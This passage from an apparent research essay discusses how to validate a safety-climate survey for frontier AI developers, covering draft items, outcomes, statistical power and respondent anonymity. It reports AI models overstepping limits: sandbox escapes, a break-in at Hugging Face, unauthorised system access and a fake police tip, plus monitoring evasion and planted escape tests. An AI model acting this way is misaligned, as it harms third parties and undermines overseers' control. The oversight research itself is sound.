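Separate scores would show when a company protects its users well but rushes its tests for weapons risks. They would also let a researcher who dismisses the third danger answer questions about it, because the questions are about what managers do rather than how likely the danger is.

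Staff might still answer all three sets similarly. *Digging deeper into the shared variance among safety-related climates* (2018) combined questions on physical safety, violence prevention and civility at work, and found signs that one broad factor lay behind all three. Managers who neglect one danger may neglect the others, or employees may answer according to their general opinion of the company.

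A short questionnaire would make differences between the dangers hard to detect. If each set had three statements with an average correlation of 0.50, and the true correlation between two sets were 0.80, the difference between one person's two scores would have a reliability of only 0.38. Using six statements per set would raise it to 0.55. The three sets would then have 18 statements in total, as many as the bank scale. Averaging over many people would improve the reliability further.

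### Draft statements

The statements in the table are invented examples that nobody has tested. Each describes a conflict between safety and something else the company wants, and refers to a choice that at least some employees could observe. Respondents would mark how strongly they agree, as in NOSACQ-50.

| Danger | Draft statement | Observable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | When tests show that an update gives dangerous medical advice, executives hold it back until someone fixes it. | Whether the update waited |
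| Harm to users | My direct manager lets us fix a known harm to users before we start on new features. | What the team worked on next |
| Severe misuse | When tests for help with biological weapons are unfinished, executives move the launch date. | Whether the date moved |
| Severe misuse | Executives keep restrictions on dangerous requests even when a large customer objects. | Whether the restrictions stayed |
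| Severe misuse | My direct manager gives testers more time when a result about weapons is unclear. | Whether testers repeated the test before the launch |
| Loss of control | When a model evades monitoring during training, executives stop the training until someone finds the cause. | Whether the training stopped |
| Loss of control | My direct manager waits for the agreed checks before giving a model access to new tools. | Whether the checks or the access came first |
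| All three | People who oppose a launch because of these dangers get the same opportunities afterwards as their colleagues. | Which work and promotions they got |

The questions are about what usually happens because a single event can mislead. An executive who wanted a better score could postpone one minor launch and publicize the delay to all employees. A shortage of computer chips can also delay a launch, and employees who had watched several launches would be better able to distinguish such delays from those made for safety.

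Some employees will have seen no such conflict. A careful company might finish its tests so early that it never has to move a launch date, and someone in billing might not know whether a date was ever moved. The form should offer "I have not been able to see this" as a separate answer, which would avoid the confusion that a neutral option caused in the Nordic trials.

This answer would also show how far a company's score can be trusted. If 80 per cent of staff could never see what executives do about unfinished tests, the average would reflect only the other 20 per cent, many of whom might be managers. NFA discards anyone who answers fewer than half the items in a dimension, which would then remove most of the company from the results on executives. Surveyors should publish, next to the score, the share of staff in each kind of job who gave this answer.

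## Testing an adapted questionnaire inside AI developers

Nobody has tested the draft statements, so a validation study would begin by checking their wording. Researchers could ask roughly 20 employees in different jobs to explain each statement in their own words and say which executives they had in mind. After rewriting the statements people misread, they would give the questionnaire to a few hundred staff and run the usual checks on its scales and on how closely colleagues' answers agree. They would then survey the teams, count safety-related events over the following months, and see whether teams with worse scores had handled safety worse.

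Before sending out that survey, the researchers should publish which score they expect to predict which outcome. Four scores and five outcomes make 20 pairs. If no score were related to any outcome and the pairs were independent, there would still be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one pair would look significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Outcomes a study could count

Catastrophes are too rare to test the questionnaire against. A useful outcome happens often, has a date and leaves a record that staff cannot change unnoticed. It needs to happen often because chance causes most of the differences between teams when counts are low. Suppose that teams' true rates of some lapse vary with a standard deviation of half the average. Chance then accounts for 80 per cent of the variation between their counts if teams average one lapse each during the study, and 29 per cent if they average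 ten.

| Outcome | Where the record is | How a company could improve the figure without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or shortened evaluations | Test plans and computing logs | Plan fewer tests |
| Overdue fixes | Issue tracker | Set later deadlines or call the fault minor |
| Time from incident to detection | Logs of what models did | Never search old logs |
| Time from detection to report | Messages and official notices | Delay declaring that there was an incident |
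| Legal incident reports | Filings with regulators | Interpret the legal threshold narrowly |
| Incidents that outsiders find | Complaints and other companies' logs | Restrict what outsiders can see |

Skipped and shortened evaluations are the best main outcome. They involve the same choice between safety and schedule that the questionnaire covers, and a busy team runs enough evaluations to give a meaningful count. To stop companies from planning fewer evaluations, the researchers would collect each evaluation plan well before the launch. An evaluation would count as shortened if it got less time or computing power than planned. Overdue fixes are a reasonable second choice if someone outside the team decides how serious each fault is.

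A real case shows how to date an incident and its detection. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

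Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, or 81 in all. A study should measure the two periods separately, because detection depends heavily on monitoring tools, whereas managers decide when to tell an outsider. The nine days are therefore more relevant to management commitment, although Anthropic may have spent some of them working out what had happened.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a wider account of such behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of action, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around a fee or token to reach data, and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations affected and leaves out some details, partly at their request. The dates of discovery and notification came from the police, so researchers could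 not rely on a company's published reports for such dates and would need its internal records.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, among the missed transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

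A company that never searched for these cases would have reported none. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same accidental connection to the internet, so they are not independent signs of a poor safety climate.

Researchers could avoid the problem of undiscovered incidents by planting harmless incidents themselves, as companies already do with fake phishing emails. For example, they could hide a fake escape attempt in each team's logs and time how long the team takes to notice and report it. Every team would face the same number of incidents, and any that a team missed would count as failures instead of being left out of the data. A few senior managers would have to approve the test and keep it secret.

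### Why legal reports would be a poor outcome

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these incidents include loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards.

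However, the law excludes incidents during safety evaluations, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The article reports that OpenAI was running such an evaluation in the summer of 2026 when its models escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a state official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, and a lawmaker said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

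Even if companies filed conscientiously, researchers would have little to analyse. The 15 days begin at discovery, so a company that takes 72 days to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. The state keeps individual reports out of its public records and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymised totals, which researchers could not match to companies, let alone teams. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but again the company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough.

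Outsiders sometimes find incidents without the developer's help. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own test. Such discoveries are hard to suppress, but they are rare and depend on how alert the victim is.

### Seven companies or 160 teams

If seven frontier developers took part, researchers could correlate the companies' scores with their outcomes. To reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, the correlation would have to exceed

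r = t / √(t² + n − 2) = 2.571 / √(6.61 + 5) = 0.75

Here n is the number of companies, and t is the value from a standard statistical table for seven data points. The prospective studies of work groups averaged only about 0.22 (ignoring the minus sign) before correction for measurement error.

If the true correlation among AI developers were also 0.22, a study of seven companies would find a significant result about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if there were no true correlation. Surveying thousands of people at each company would make the company averages more reliable, but the study would still have only seven data points.

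The number of groups needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The function artanh converts the correlation to a scale on which its margin of error depends only on n. For r = 0.22, this gives

n = (2.80 / 0.2237)² + 3 ≈ 160

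There are far fewer than 160 frontier developers, so a comparison between companies cannot validate the questionnaire, but a comparison between teams might. A hypothetical company with 3,000 employees in teams of ten would have 300 teams, of which perhaps 100 build, test or release models. Two such companies would provide enough teams, as long as researchers compared each team only with others in the same company.

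Fewer teams might be enough if the study measures staff behaviour instead of incidents. In the factories Zohar and Luria studied, supervisors' scores correlated at 0.38 with the safe behaviour that observers recorded. Detecting a correlation of that size takes about 52 groups. Planning for 160 would still be wise, because nobody knows whether factory results carry over to software teams.

Researchers can test the questionnaire's statements about direct managers by comparing teams within a company, but not its statements about executives, because the teams all have the same executives. To test those, researchers could compare what staff said about executives before each launch with the tests cut ahead of it. Seven companies with four major launches a year would provide 84 launches in three years. But launches at one company would often involve the same executives, so the 84 launches would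 provide less evidence than 84 independent cases.

### What growth and reorganisation do to the sample

The estimate of 160 teams holds only if most people answer and the teams stay together. The averages of ten-person teams might have a reliability of 0.50 when everyone answers, as in the invented company used earlier. If only four people per team answered, the reliability would fall to 0.29, a correlation of 0.22 would shrink to about 0.17, and the study would need about 280 teams.

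Reorganisation removes teams altogether. If 15 per cent of teams dissolve, merge or change managers each quarter, 72 per cent will remain after six months and 52 per cent after a year. To finish with 160 teams, the researchers would have to start with about 220 for a six-month study and more than 300 for a one-year study. The losses may not be random, because executives may break up a team that is in trouble, which would remove some of the most informative cases. Researchers should therefore count each team's outcomes up to the day it dissolves.

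Team growth causes different problems. When a team of ten hires ten more people, the old survey covers only half its members. The newcomers have seen few launches and may have little to report in the next survey. A growing team also runs more tests, so it can cut more of them without becoming less careful. The outcome should therefore be the share of planned tests that the team cut, not the total number.

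Quarterly surveys would keep the scores current, and they should preferably be short so that staff keep answering. But four surveys of the same 40 teams would provide less information than one survey of 160 teams, because a team that rushes its tests in spring will probably rush them in autumn too.

### Resources the study must record

For each team, researchers would need to record how many people work on safety, how much computing power they have, how long evaluations are supposed to take and how tight the deadline is. Partial correlation can then adjust for these differences, though it would hide part of a manager's influence if that manager decided the staffing.

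Evaluation time could be both a resource to control for and an outcome to predict. If a team plans 20 days of tests but gets 12, the 20 planned days are the resource and the eight lost days are the outcome. Controlling for the 12 days would remove much of the variation the study is meant to predict.

Researchers should measure deadline pressure from calendar dates, for example as the number of days between the finished model and the planned launch. This is a fair control when comparing team leads if executives set the launch date, but if the team lead set it, a tight deadline may be a result of the lead's priorities.

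New monitoring tools could also cut detection times suddenly, without any change in managers' priorities, so the study should record when each team received them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action and alerts a human.

Controlling for four variables barely reduces the effective sample size when the study compares 160 teams. If it compared seven companies instead, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant after the same controls.

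Outsiders can see very little of this information. Z.ai's published count of 20 to 30 technical safety staff is unusual. According to Transformer, reports suggested that Meta's October 2025 layoffs fell especially heavily on safety and privacy workers, but that isn't a headcount. No frontier developer appears to publish regular figures for the computing power its safety teams receive, or for planned and actual evaluation time.

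Regulators receive more information than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But those summaries don't cover resources, so participating companies would have to agree to share their payroll and computing records with the researchers.

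They would also have to agree on definitions. An engineer who filters dangerous material out of training data might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. This difference would distort comparisons between companies but matter much less for comparisons between teams that use the same definition.

### Why staff might not answer honestly

Many employees of AI companies own shares or options in them. According to the technology news site The Information, it emerged in May 2024 that OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. OpenAI has since removed that policy, but employees may remember it, and may remember that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity by refusing to sign.

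Owning shares alone gives an employee little reason to lie in a survey. Among 1,000 respondents, one person who answers 5 instead of 2 raises the company's average by 0.003, which will not affect the share price. Fear of being identified is a stronger reason to lie, because a dismissed employee can lose unvested equity. Surveyors should therefore worry more about anonymity than about share ownership.

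Confidentiality agreements may discourage people from answering at all. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Transformer reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Participating companies should state in writing that answering the survey does not breach any agreement. Without that assurance, cautious employees will stay silent, and they may be the ones who notice skipped tests.

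A dismissal in another team can also make people afraid to answer. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to Koch. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and one says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Whoever is right, colleagues might reasonably hesitate to answer an outside organisation's questions.

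Not all employees are afraid to speak up, however. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower AI development. Signing a letter about the whole industry is probably less risky than criticising one's own manager, but the number of signatures suggests many staff would answer an anonymous survey frankly.

Whistleblower policies help only a little. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was preparing to publish one in December 2025. OpenAI then updated its own, according to The Information. Transformer criticised OpenAI's original policy for running its reporting channels through the legal team, which also has to defend the company. OpenAI can also dismiss most of its staff at will.

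These policies protect people who report wrongdoing, but a survey answer such as "my manager does not wait for the agreed checks" may not describe wrongdoing. According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the danger could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Most survey answers would describe dangers far below that threshold.

### Anonymity, missing answers and loyalty

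Removing names does not make a small team's answers anonymous. Suppose a company publishes an average of 3.5 for a department of 12 people and 3.8 for a team of nine within it. Readers could then calculate that the other three people averaged 2.6, and their manager could probably guess who gave low scores.

Surveyors often protect staff by withholding results for very small groups, but the validation study needs results from every team. An outside body can solve this by holding the team scores and matching them with the outcomes, while the company sees only results for large departments. The outside body should also ask as little as possible about age, tenure and job title, since these can identify someone even in a large department.

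People who don't answer may have different views from those who do. If 42 per cent of staff respond and 80 per cent of them agree with a statement, the share of all staff who would agree could be anywhere from 34 to 92 per cent. Those extremes are unlikely, but a high percentage means little without the response rate. Researchers should also compare response rates between teams and ask departing employees to complete the survey, so that the results include critics who leave.

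Loyalty can affect answers even when nobody is afraid to answer honestly. Some employees join an AI company because they believe in its mission, for instance that careful people should be the first to build advanced AI. Some of them may excuse a shortcut if they think a less careful rival would otherwise win, while others may judge their managers more harshly than an outsider would.

Including a few statements that can be checked against records would help detect overly generous answers. One might be "The launch date of our last major model moved because tests were unfinished." If most of a team agrees but records show the date didn't change, the team's other answers may also be too generous. Staff who simply didn't know would make mistakes in both directions.

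Scores could also become targets if executives' bonuses or a company's licence depended on them. A manager might then remind the team before the survey that a poor result would bring an audit. Brief training in how to talk about safety could also raise scores. Surveyors can make the scores harder to manipulate by choosing statements at random from a larger tested pool and keeping the results out of decisions about pay. They should also keep comparing scores with shortened evaluations and planted incidents, because a rise in scores with no change in either would suggest that managers had learned to influence the survey.

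### Who should run the survey

| Run by | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Has the staff lists, team structure and records | Staff may fear that managers will trace their answers, and the company can keep bad results private |
| A contractor the company hires | Can keep individual answers from managers | The company pays the contractor and may control what it publishes |
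| A non-profit | Does not depend on the company | Usually has no staff list, so cannot calculate a response rate or identify teams |
| A regulator | Can put the same questions to every company | Staff may protect their employer from punishment |

Deepwater Horizon's owner summarised its contractor's findings more favourably than the workers' comments suggested. AIWI avoids that conflict of interest, but its respondents don't have to name their employer, so it can't link their answers to a team's record. Norway's offshore regulator surveys staff at every company and also collects data on leaks, so its approach is a good model for a validation study.

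The closest precedent for office work is a risk culture survey by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* describes a pilot of the survey at ten general insurers in March and April 2021. APRA invited every employee, about 11,600 people, to answer roughly 40 questions, and 62 per cent responded. APRA included one question to check whether respondents were paying attention, and discarded the answers of the fifth who failed it.

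Later that year APRA surveyed 18 banks and similar lenders, sending about 165,500 invitations. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports response rates of 42 per cent at the five largest banks and 59 per cent at the others. Between 6 and 7 per cent failed the attention check. APRA took the response rates and the low failure rate as signs that staff were engaged, but more than half of the staff invited at the five largest banks did not respond.

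Executives were again more positive than their staff. Three quarters of executives believed the bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while employees in legal, risk and compliance jobs were much less positive. Executives' answers on whether people felt safe to speak up were also about eight percentage points more favourable than those of ordinary employees.

APRA reports a "clear correlation" between the survey results and its supervisors' experience of most institutions, which is encouraging because supervisors have sources other than staff opinion. But APRA published no figure for the correlation and does not say whether the supervisors formed their views without seeing the scores. Low scores often matched weaknesses that supervisors had already found, so the correlation does not show that the survey predicts new ones.

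Some of APRA's questions cover resources, such as whether staff had enough budget, systems and skills to improve risk management. A study of safety climate would have to score these separately.

APRA compared the institutions in the pilot by dividing them into quarters, from best to worst. This method always puts some institutions in the bottom quarter, even if all of them are good. With seven AI developers, the bottom quarter would contain one or two companies.

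Libatique reports in *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services* that APRA had surveyed 61 institutions and invited more than 230,000 employees to take part within about 18 months. Even a study of 61 institutions would detect a correlation of 0.22 only about four times in ten. APRA nevertheless showed that a regulator can put the same questions to the staff of competing companies and get tens of thousands of answers.

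For AI developers, it would probably be best for a regulator or a group of universities to commission the survey and a contractor to run it. Companies would supply staff lists, resource figures and outcome records but would not see team scores. During the validation study, the regulator should not see scores for named companies either, since staff may answer differently if they expect a penalty. No AI regulator appears to run such a survey yet, so the first study would depend on companies that volunteer, which may well be more careful than those that refuse.

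### What a score could justify at each stage

| Evidence so far | Reasonable use of a score | Use to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff understand the statements as intended | Choosing topics for confidential interviews | Any comparison between teams |
| Answers form reliable scales, and teammates agree | Private feedback to large departments | Publishing a ranking of companies |
| Worse team scores come before more shortened evaluations, after allowing for resources | Auditing the lowest-scoring teams first, in the companies studied | Penalising a team or its manager |
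| The result holds at other companies, with a regulator reading the scores | Inspecting a company sooner or for longer | Refusing a licence or imposing a fine because of the score |

Before the company goes beyond private feedback and uses the scores to choose audits, the researchers should require the correlation's confidence interval to exclude zero. If 160 teams gave a correlation of 0.22 in the expected direction, the interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.36. That would justify using the scores to decide which teams to audit first, though they might help only slightly. If the correlation were 0.05, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.20. The link would probably be weaker than the average in the injury studies, and the company should choose its audits by other means.

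If survey scores rise sharply in the first year of official use but teams still shorten as many evaluations as before, the regulator should stop using the scores and return to confidential interviews.

Scores for executives need a stricter limit and should only prompt questions, because a successful study of teams would leave the statements about executives largely untested. For example, if 60 per cent of testers said that executives launch models before the tests are finished, a regulator could ask to see the test plans and launch dates for the last three models.

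No feasible study could show that a score predicts catastrophes, so a good score should never exempt a company from inspection. A regulator that inspects low-scoring companies first should also inspect some high-scoring ones, chosen at random. Those inspections would show how often high-scoring companies have problems that the survey missed.
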